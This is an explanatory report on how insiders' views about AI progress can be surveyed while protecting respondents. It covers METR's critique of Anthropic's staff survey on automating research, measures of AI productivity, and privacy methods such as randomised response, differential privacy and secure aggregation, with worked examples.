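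Numerical surveys with small panels have a similar problem. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) surveyed 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about faster AI progress. In a group of eight, even an outsider can sometimes work out one person's answer by subtraction if the organiser publishes results for overlapping subgroups. Suppose the published mean probability of some event was 40% for all eight panellists and 35% for the seven who did not work at an AI company. Eight times 40 minus seven times 35 is 75, so the one company employee must have said 75%.

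Organisers can avoid exposing respondents by deciding which subgroups they will report before they collect any answers, and by refusing to report small ones. Adding random noise to individual answers also works, but a group of eight is far too small for the noise to average out. Refusing to break down the results is simpler, but it often removes the figure readers wanted. Since few insiders agree to answer, the respondents from any one AI company are nearly always too few for their views to be published safely.

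## Surveys that AI companies run on their own staff

AI companies can survey their own employees much more easily than outsiders can. Employees use the newest models every day and can discuss secret results because their answers stay inside the company. But the company pays the respondents, often knows who gave which answer, and decides what to publish. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on such a survey to judge whether one of its models could already do a researcher's job.

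### Why Anthropic turned to its staff

Under Anthropic's risk policy at the time, a model crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. For any such model, the company had to maintain a specified level of security, describe the main risks of the model pursuing goals its developers never intended, and explain how it had reduced those risks.

Anthropic had relied on automated research tasks to show that its models were below the threshold, but Mythos Preview later beat those tasks. A model that passes them may still be far from ready to replace a researcher, because the tasks are short and have clear goals, while a researcher's job includes weeks of ambiguous work.

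Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's automated tests. In one, it had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard tools and a 427-fold speed-up with experimental ones. It scored 0.61 on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, and the company considered only scores below 0.6 low enough to rule out the threshold. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer gave useful evidence, and based its judgement mainly on a survey of sixteen employees.

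The survey mostly affected what Anthropic told the public about the model. Opus 4.6 already ran under the required security, and Anthropic had promised to write the risk report anyway, so that its safeguards would not depend on such a difficult judgement.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked the sixteen employees whether Opus 4.6 had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and access to other programs). Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research and maintenance roles. It acknowledged that people with less experience of a model are also worse at judging it.

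Eleven said that replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely with the improvements, and two that it was already possible. Several of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that conflicted with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been judging an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of sixteen.

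The model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each release, also includes the original split. According to the card, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, which is hard to reconcile with a count of zero. Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would be too many. It expected a model past the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its teams, so the original five might not have changed its conclusion.

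In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used the survey to help argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. According to the report, none of the participants believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

### What METR objected to

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR used them to write its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most detailed public critique of a company's staff survey.

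METR's most damaging point is that the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen had thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low, the survey would have produced the same zero as if they had all thought it was one in a thousand.

METR also doubted that employees could answer the question accurately even with better options, because its own trials had shown how badly people estimate AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better tools when the respondent had not used the model much.

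METR thought the survey's wording could also make staff understate what the model could do. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and its first line told staff that their answers were a main input in ruling that level out or in. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling staff the survey's purpose, but was concerned about the combined effect of the title, the opening and the table label.

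Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could have missed people who gave a reassuring answer by mistake. Suppose four of the sixteen really think the model will qualify, and a quarter of these believers and a quarter of the twelve doubters misread the question. One believer then answers "unlikely" and three doubters answer "likely". Following up on the six "likely" answers corrects the three doubters but misses the fourth believer, so the company counts three believers instead of four. METR added that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It found no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it saw only Anthropic's summaries.

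Those messages also show that the survey wasn't anonymous, since an employee who gave a worrying answer had to explain it to the company.

The sample of sixteen was also small. Even if it had been drawn at random from the technical staff and the zero was accurate, about one in six of all technical staff could have disagreed. If that many did, a random sample of sixteen would include none of them about one time in twenty.

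The figure of zero was wrong because one of the five people whom Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR argued that the accurate summary was fifteen people below 50% and one without an answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report, so it published a second version of its review without this complaint, but METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original.

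METR's remaining objection was that Anthropic had asked about full replacement of researchers, so the survey's results could not rule out dangerously fast AI progress. Progress could become that fast even if people still set the direction while AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results.

METR rated the survey's answer options, the staff's doubtful calibration and the neglect of partial automation as significant problems, and rated the framing, follow-up and sample size as minor ones. It recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of how long each had used the model and with what access. To get earlier warning, it suggested tracking indicators that might change sooner, such as research spending and the efficiency of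 training methods.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests supported this and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. A weak survey would matter much more for a model that the company keeps to itself, because there would be no evidence from public use.

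### The terms of METR's access

METR began the review on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement with a small team. The two sides discussed it in a joint chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both versions of the review on 27 April.

METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic, so Anthropic checked the text before publication and could remove sensitive information. METR could tell readers about any removals, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication. METR said this was because the process was still a pilot, and that it wanted to end the veto.

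Anthropic would have found it hard to use a veto quietly, because it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. But a reviewer that hopes for access to the next model has a reason to be polite about this one, even if nobody mentions a veto. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

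The terms of a later industry-wide study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, were better in one respect, because the participating companies had no right to approve its publication.

### Four meanings of "productivity"

In April 2026 Anthropic asked eighteen employees whether Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four saw a 50% chance of the company having such a replacement within three months. Anthropic did not follow up this time, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

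Before any follow-up, about three in ten respondents gave a worrying answer about each model, although Anthropic considered Mythos Preview far better at autonomous research than any earlier model. Staff may have come to expect more of an entry-level researcher, or the samples may be too small to show the difference. Anthropic treated the survey only as support for what it had concluded from daily use.

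Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all. METR (2026) describes this as a Slack poll of 130 people. The fourfold figure comes from this poll and is a geometric mean, which gives extreme answers less weight than an ordinary mean does. The sixteen Opus 4.6 respondents had given estimates from 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2 and an ordinary mean of about 2.5. The two polls used different groups and different averages, so nobody can tell how much of the increase from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview came from the model.

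Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's response, objected that Anthropic had not explained what "productivity" meant. He distinguished four meanings, which can give very different numbers for the same person. For example, an engineer might have spent a 40-hour week fixing a training program before using AI. With AI, the same fixes take 30 hours, and the engineer spends the other ten building dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The company values the dashboards as much as eight hours of fixing.

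| Meaning | Question | This engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | 3 times |
| Serial labour acceleration | How much faster would staff have to work, without AI, for the company to do as well? | 1.2 times |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many staff, without AI, would the company need to do as well? | More than 1.2 times, since larger teams lose time to coordination |
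| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the output came from AI? | Perhaps 90%, counted in lines of code |

Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 for Anthropic was for serial labour acceleration, which is most relevant to how fast AI improves. Someone answering a quick poll is more likely to compare this week's tasks with and without AI. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents made that comparison and so overestimated their gains.

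Anthropic warned against reading the fourfold figure as fourfold progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, and the supply does not grow when they work faster. Anthropic estimated that AI was making overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar gap in data from 718 firms. AI tools raised coding productivity, but output rose by less, partly because colleagues took longer to review the extra code.

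Greenblatt accepted that computing power limits progress but thought Anthropic had exaggerated how much. Greenblatt's rough formula makes the pace of research equal to labour speed to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. If staff work four times faster with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times faster (4^0.55). Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times faster. Doubling overall progress would require staff to work 5.3 times faster, far less than the forty times that Anthropic's claim implies. For the forty-times figure to hold, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25.

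Greenblatt thought any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 was somewhat plausible. Across that range, staff working four times faster would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. The upper figure exceeds the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration, so the exponent matters about as much as the survey. If Anthropic's poll measured only a general impression, its factor of ten may not refer to labour speed. Greenblatt asked the company to explain its model or have outsiders check it.

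Greenblatt also called for a third party to survey or interview employees, managers and leaders at AI companies, using the same questions everywhere. Greenblatt thought the most useful respondents would be people who understood the different meanings and had thought about AI forecasting, even if they weren't typical employees. METR similarly recommends asking managers or people who study productivity. Both prefer well-informed respondents to the cross-section of staff that Anthropic sought for Opus 4.6. But an expert group at one company would be small, and its members would be easy to identify.

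### Why people misjudge their own speed

METR's scepticism about staff surveys comes largely from a trial it ran in early 2025. It gave sixteen experienced open-source developers real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took about 20% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points.

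The developers had just finished the tasks and had no reason to flatter anyone, so neither anonymity nor better incentives would have fixed their error. They had to compare the time they had spent with a guess at how long the same task would have taken without AI. Waiting for a model to write code may feel easier than writing it, and people can mistake less effort for less time.

That trial tested much weaker tools than Anthropic's staff used in 2026, so it can't show that the staff were slower than they thought. Repeating it has become difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, that gave an unreliable result. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50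 an hour also changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could see published work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

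This survey also had weaknesses, including a response rate of about 2% among people contacted by email. But one of its questions allows a later check on the respondents. Their median estimates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR hopes to ask the same people again and compare the forecast with what they report then. That would test their consistency, but it wouldn't reveal an error that everyone keeps making.

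*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids self-reports and refusals to work without AI, but it measures the gain from a better model, not from AI as a whole. The task also had a clear goal and an easily measured result, the conditions in which models tend to do best.

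### Counting completed tasks

OpenAI has put more weight on records of what its staff and their AI agents do than on staff estimates. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. Researchers were also posting fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel, apparently because agents now answered their questions.

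In November OpenAI published a sequel with the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026). The company also used an AI system to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, judge whether each task had succeeded, and estimate how long it would have taken a person. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

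These figures describe real work, and OpenAI can produce them every month. Unlike a single productivity multiplier, they also show where agents fail. OpenAI counted what its agents had already done, whereas the sixteen Anthropic employees had to predict what a model would be able to do in three months.

The numbers still depend on judgement, however, because an AI system decides what counts as success and how long a person would have needed. In September OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. If agents clearly succeed at 30 tasks out of 100 and clearly fail at 35, with the other 35 uncertain, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

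The success rate also changes as researchers hand over different tasks. It rises when they learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that work, even if the agents do not improve, and falls when they grow more ambitious and delegate harder work. A completed task may also have as little value as the dashboards in the earlier example.

Counting code has a related problem. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that other work can limit code output. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of planning and checking, and that work used to take half the week, even instant coding could only double output. Spending is no better as a guide to value, because the company pays rather than the employees. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up $23,000 a day in agent costs.

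Measuring work this way gives employees no privacy from their employer, which holds the logs of everything they ask an agent to do. Outsiders see only totals. In September, OpenAI omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from one of its charts, which also makes it harder to trace a figure to one person.

### An outside team with inside data

Between August and October 2026, at Anthropic's invitation, METR carried out a study close to the third-party one that Greenblatt had asked for. A small team spent eleven weeks studying internal test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in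 computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

In summer 2026, before its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model remained well below the level of the company's human engineers at AI research, and that METR's testing was consistent with this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

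Readers can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much of the argument is missing, but not what the missing part contains.

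## Hiding individual answers with noise and cryptography

The Philadelphia Fed, the organisers of LEAP and Anthropic can all match answers to names, so respondents have to trust them. Statisticians and cryptographers have found ways to reduce the need for that trust. In randomised response, people add randomness to their own answers before anyone sees them. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's answer can change what is published. Secure aggregation lets several parties compute a total without any of them seeing the individual inputs. These methods work well with thousands of people or a hundred companies, but insiders who agree to answer questions usually number a few dozen at most, and only about five companies lead the field.

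### Tossing a coin before answering

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Stanley Warner argued that people would cooperate more if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. He proposed a spinner that pointed to group A or group B with known probabilities. Each respondent spun it where the interviewer couldn't see and reported only whether it had pointed to their own group. Members of either group could answer "yes", so the answer didn't reveal which group a respondent belonged to. From the number of yeses and the spinner's probabilities, the interviewer could work out roughly how many people belonged to each group.

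For example, suppose a survey asks twenty engineers at an AI company whether they expect AI to do all of the company's research by 2028. Each engineer tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever they believe. An engineer whose true answer is yes then has a three in four chance of saying yes, and one whose true answer is no has a one in four chance.

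On average, half of the engineers answer at random and half of those say yes, so random yeses make up a quarter of all answers. The organiser subtracts 0.25 from the share of yeses, then doubles the result because only half of the group answered truthfully. If the true answer is yes for five of the twenty engineers, the expected number of yeses is 5 × 0.75 + 15 × 0.25 = 7.5, or 37.5% of the answers. The organiser then calculates 2 × (0.375 − 0.25) = 25%, which is the true share.

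A manager who got hold of the forms would learn little about any one engineer. If the manager already thought that a quarter of the staff would truthfully answer yes, seeing a "yes" from a particular engineer would raise the chance that this was the engineer's true answer from 25% to 50%. That is grounds for suspicion, but the engineer can always say that the answer came from the coin flip.

The estimate for the whole group also becomes much less precise. Each answer has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the number of yeses among twenty people has a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.1875), or about 1.9. Dividing by twenty and doubling gives a standard error of 19 percentage points. An organiser who gets an estimate of 25% can't rule out 5% or 45%. About one time in twenty, fewer than five people will say yes and the estimate will be negative. With 1,000 people, the standard error falls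 to about 3 points.

Whether the coin flips are worthwhile depends on how many people would lie if asked directly. Among the twenty engineers, five have a true answer of yes, and each of them who lies moves the result of a direct question 5 percentage points away from the true share. The coin flips give a more accurate estimate only if at least four of the five would lie. Among 1,000 engineers, 250 of whom have a true answer of yes, the coin flips are more accurate once about one in nine of those 250 would lie.

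Warner made the same comparison for a survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to group A and a tenth of those deny it. Direct questions give a figure about 6 points too low, and asking more people doesn't reduce that error. Using a spinner that points to A 70% of the time cuts the average squared error to two-fifths of what direct questions give. If everybody would answer direct questions truthfully, the spinner only makes the estimate less precise. With the spinner at 75%, which is mathematically equivalent to the two coins, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers.

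All of this assumes that people follow the coin, but an engineer who thinks the company's safety tests are fine may refuse to tick "the safety tests are inadequate" just because a coin landed on heads. If all fifteen engineers whose true answer is no refused to give a false yes, the organiser would get only 3.75 yeses on average, and the formula would put the share who think the tests are inadequate at minus 12.5%. Researchers who have checked answers against known behaviour have had mixed results, and some versions of the technique did no better than asking directly.

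Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues, in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, worked on a version that asks nobody to give a false answer. Respondents see a sensitive statement next to a harmless one and choose between two answers, either that exactly one statement is true or that both or neither are. The harmless statement could be "My mother was born between January and March". This is true for about a quarter of people, so the arithmetic is the same as for the two coins. Some respondents will still tick a box at random without reading. To detect and correct for this, Sayed and colleagues added statements to which they already knew the answers.

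A forecast is usually a probability, not a yes or no. Warner suggested splitting incomes into five bands and asking a separate randomised question about each, and the same method works for probabilities. But giving five randomised answers reveals more than giving one, and with twenty people the estimate for each band would still have a standard error of 19 percentage points.

### What epsilon measures

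Differential privacy puts a number on how much a person's answer can reveal. Imagine two versions of a survey that are identical except for one person's answer. A method of publishing results is differentially private if every possible result is almost as likely in one version as in the other:

Pr[result in version 1] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in version 2]

The inequality must hold for every result and every person's answer, and also with the versions swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets how close the probabilities must be. At an epsilon of 0, the two versions give every result with the same probability, so the results reveal nothing. At 1, the probabilities can differ by up to a factor of about 2.7, and at 10 by up to a factor of about 22,000.

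In the coin scheme, an engineer says yes with probability 0.75 if the true answer is yes and 0.25 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Epsilon is higher for Warner's five bands because moving a forecast from one band to another changes the true answer to two of the five questions. The ratio can then reach 3 × 3 = 9, which gives an epsilon of about 2.2.

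The definition also limits how much taking part can raise someone's risk of harm. If an employee has a 1% chance of being fired over the survey's results when their answer is left out, including it can raise that chance to at most 2.7% at an epsilon of 1. This holds even if the employer knows how everyone else answered.

If respondents trust the person who collects the answers, that person can add the noise once, to the final result. If twenty engineers each state a probability between 0% and 100%, one person can move the mean by at most 5 points, by switching from 0% to 100%. The collector draws a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides, and adds it to the mean. The distribution's scale has to be the largest possible effect of one person, divided by epsilon. At an epsilon of 1, the scale is 5 points and the standard deviation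 is √2 × 5, or about 7 points. The noise will exceed 15 points in either direction about one time in twenty.

Noise of seven points is tolerable. If the engineers' forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points and the twenty are a random sample of a large staff, the mean already has a standard error of 5.6 points, and the noise raises it to 9. If the engineers didn't trust the collector, each would have to add enough noise to their own forecast to hide a change from 0% to 100%, and the mean of the twenty noisy forecasts would have a standard error of 32 points. Trusting the collector therefore makes the result more than three times as precise, but a court order or a hacker could then expose the original forecasts.

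Noise also protects against subtraction attacks. In the earlier example, an outsider worked out one panellist's forecast from the mean of all eight forecasts and the mean of the other seven. If the organiser adds noise to each mean at an epsilon of 1, the outsider's result has a standard deviation of 200 points, which makes it too imprecise to be useful. But the published means have standard deviations of about 18 and 20 points, so honest readers learn little from them either.

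Differential privacy doesn't hide what is true of a whole group. If a survey finds that 95% of a company's engineers consider its safety tests inadequate, a manager will suspect every engineer there of sharing that view, including those who never answered. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because the survey would have found much the same without any one of them. The guarantee is also weaker for people who act together. If five colleagues agree on their answers, the epsilon for the group is five times that for one person.

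### Real epsilons, and asking twice

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), which Near, Darais and colleagues wrote for NIST, the national standards agency, is the US government's advice on checking such claims. NIST notes that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, but that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt well. A software vendor may promise, for instance, that nobody can ever re-identify a person in the data. An employee who sees "differentially private" on a survey should ask what the epsilon is, what it covers and who adds the noise.

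Epsilons in practice are often much higher than 1. According to the University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy*, 2, 4 or 8 is typical for each feature of an application, and these add up quickly. The blogger Ted's list of real deployments includes Google's method of finding new words for its phone keyboard. Each word a phone sends has an epsilon of 10, which is weak protection by itself. Combining it with words from many other phones tightens the guarantee to an epsilon of 0.32, with a tiny allowance for failure. However, that guarantee covers only one word, and a user can contribute 60 words in 60 days.

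Asking the same people repeatedly weakens the guarantee, because the epsilons of successive surveys add up. A monthly survey with an epsilon of 1 reaches a total of 12 after a year, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 160,000. To keep the total for the year at 1, the collector would have to use an epsilon of 1/12 each month. The noise on a mean of twenty forecasts would then have a standard deviation of 85 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

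The sum is a worst case, and actual attacks are often less effective. An attacker who knows nineteen of the twenty forecasts and sees twelve monthly means, each released at an epsilon of 1, can average out some of the noise. If the last forecaster never changes their mind, the attacker's estimate of that forecast has a standard error of about 41 points. After three years, the planned length of LEAP, the standard error would be about 24 points.

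Coin tosses protect people's answers for a much shorter time. An engineer whose true answer is yes and who tosses fresh coins every month will say yes about nine times in a year, while one whose true answer is no will say it about three times. Nine yeses in twelve are 729 times as likely from the first engineer as from the second. Engineers can avoid this by tossing once and repeating the same answer every month until they change their minds. But then a changed answer shows that something has happened, which may be what the employer most wants to hide. Prediction markets have a worse version of this problem because the price can move with every trade.

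Laplace noise protects only numbers, not the written explanations that LEAP collects. Adding it to the published result also doesn't hide who took part if the employer can see which staff opened the survey on a work laptop.

### A total that nobody can take apart

Secure aggregation removes the need for a trusted collector. It is a form of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly calculate something from data they keep secret from one another. Engineers developed the best-known form of secure aggregation for phones that jointly train an AI model without showing a server what each phone has learned. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the standard version, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its data and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds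 everything up.

The same trick works for forecasts. Three AI companies, A, B and C, privately put the chance of some event at 20%, 50% and 80%. Each pair agrees on a mask between 0 and 999. A and B choose 417, A and C choose 862, and B and C choose 305. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a three-digit counter does, so −62 becomes 938.

| Company | Forecast | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
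| A | 20 | + 417 + 862 | 299 |
| B | 50 | − 417 + 305 | 938 |
| C | 80 | − 862 − 305 | 913 |
| Total | 150 | 0 | 2,150, which wraps to 150 |

The coordinator sees 299, 938 and 913, each of which could correspond to any forecast. Their total is 150 modulo 1,000, so the mean forecast is 50%. The companies can agree on masks even if all their messages pass through the coordinator, because standard cryptography lets two parties set up a shared secret over a channel that others can read.

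The method gets more complicated when somebody drops out. If C never sends its number, the coordinator has only 299 and 938, which add up to 237 after wrapping and still contain the masks that C's number would have cancelled. A and B can reveal those masks, 862 and 305, and the coordinator subtracts them to get 70, the sum of 20 and 50. But if C was only late and its 913 then arrives, the coordinator can add the same masks back and get C's answer, 80.

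*LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the standard remedy. Each participant adds another random number, known only to itself, and gives the others pieces of both this number and the secrets behind its shared masks. A large enough group can use the pieces to rebuild either one. If a participant's data arrived, the others help remove its private number. If the data didn't arrive, they help remove its shared masks. They never do both for the same participant. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol still works if up to a third of the devices drop out, and remains secure if an attacker controls up to a third of them and watches everything on the server. The extra messages are a burden with thousands of phones, but wouldn't matter with five companies.

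### Collusion and lies

Masks can't prevent the kind of subtraction that exposed one of the three colleagues earlier. If A and B share their forecasts, they can subtract them from the published total of 150 and learn that C's was 80. B could also learn A's forecast without colluding, by hiring someone from A who remembers it.

Even a company that colludes with nobody learns something about its rivals' forecasts. Company A knows that they add up to 130, and since neither can exceed 100, both must be at least 30.

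Secure aggregation also makes lying easier. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that a participant in joint AI training can submit any values it likes, because the server never sees them separately and so can't easily spot a bad one. Suppose C fears regulation and enters 20 instead of 80. The total falls to 90, and the government concludes that the three companies put the chance at 30% on average. C can add back the missing 60 to get the true total, but the government and the honest companies have only the false one.

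A cryptographic protocol can require each participant to prove that its number lies between 0 and 100 without revealing the number. This would stop C from entering minus 500, but C could still enter 0 and lower the mean by 27 points. No proof can show that a company believes its forecast. Scoring forecasts later would discourage lies, but someone would have to see C's forecast to score it.

### The Boston wage study

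The longest-running public example of such a calculation is about pay. In 2013 the city of Boston set out to measure the pay gap between men and women from employers' own records, because the census relies on self-reported data. Many companies promised to help, but the project stalled. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies feared the legal and commercial risks of sharing payroll data, and that the outside organisations that might have held the data also feared lawsuits.

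Boston University offered to run the study without anyone holding the data. Its *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains the method. Each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals for each group of staff, then sends the disguised totals to the university's server and the random numbers to an independent party. That party adds up the random numbers and passes on only their sum, which the server subtracts from the sum of the disguised totals to get the true total. Mayank Varia, who leads the university's work for the state, gives the example of ten people in a circle who want to know their average salary. The first adds a secret random number to their salary and whispers the result to the second, who adds their own salary and passes the new total on. When the total returns to the first person, they subtract the random number and divide by ten.

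The circle is easy to explain, but the people on either side of you can work out your salary by comparing the number you received with the number you passed on. With pairwise masks in their basic form, all nine of the others would have to collude to work it out.

The Greater Boston wage gap study's 2016 report used data on more than 112,000 employees, about 11% of the area's workforce (City of Boston, *First-of-its-kind report on Greater Boston gender wage gap released*). In 2017, 114 companies with 166,705 employees took part (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, 2018). The latest round covered 101 organisations and 125,000 employees, and found a gap of 12 cents for every dollar that men earn, down from 23 cents in the 2016 report (Boston University, *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows*,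 2026). Massachusetts has also passed a law that requires employers with 100 or more staff to report wage data, and chose Boston University to build the platform.

Winning companies' trust was harder than the cryptography itself. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the project took two years to launch, partly because the university had to persuade nervous companies to trust an unfamiliar method. The university limited the software to a web browser and a spreadsheet, and chose a protocol simple enough to explain to executives. The protocol depends on the university and the council that runs the study not colluding, since together they could uncover any company's figures. Both would risk their reputations and legal trouble if they did.

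Mistakes are hard to find and often impossible to undo, as Lapets and colleagues learned when they used the system for a second project. In March 2018, nine companies reported how much they spent with minority-owned local businesses. One entered a number above the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team couldn't look at the entry, so it rebuilt the calculation halfway through to allow for larger numbers, without unmasking anything. In doing so, the team learned that one company's figure exceeded the limit, which anyone could have inferred from public earnings reports.

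Organisers also have to decide in advance what they want to know. Himmelsbach and colleagues say that each collection lasts about two weeks, that a new indicator needs new code, and that the questions cannot change during a round. In an ordinary survey, a researcher who notices something odd can go back to the raw answers, as Anthropic did when it contacted the five employees who had given worrying answers about Opus 4.6. With secure aggregation, Anthropic could not have identified those employees.

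### Too few companies

There appears to be no published example of secure aggregation being used to pool forecasts of AI progress. The closest parallel is probably SCRAM, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) system that large firms use to pool data on their losses from cyberattacks. According to MIT News, the system calculates with data it can't read, and each company then uses its own secret key to help unlock only the answer. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) says banks could use similar methods to measure their joint risk without showing each other their portfolios.

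SCRAM has two problems that AI companies would share. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that many of the firms SCRAM's developers approached were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing. The developers also acknowledged that with few participants, a combined figure could reveal the size of a single loss. Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, showed mathematically that the system's published totals did reveal sensitive information about individual firms. Magrefty found the existing privacy tools inadequate for such small groups and proposed two new ones. One turns whole numbers into yes-or-no questions and applies randomised response, and the other publishes summaries of clusters of similar values.

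In the three-company example, two statistics are enough for one company to work out its rivals' forecasts. A government that receives a mean of 50% will want to know whether the companies agree, so it also asks for the standard deviation. The companies can compute this without revealing their forecasts, by adding up the squares of the forecasts in the same masked way, and they get about 24 points. Company A can then work out that its rivals' forecasts add up to 130 and their squares to 8,900, and the only two numbers that fit are 50 and 80. It doesn't know which forecast belongs to which rival, but it could probably guess.

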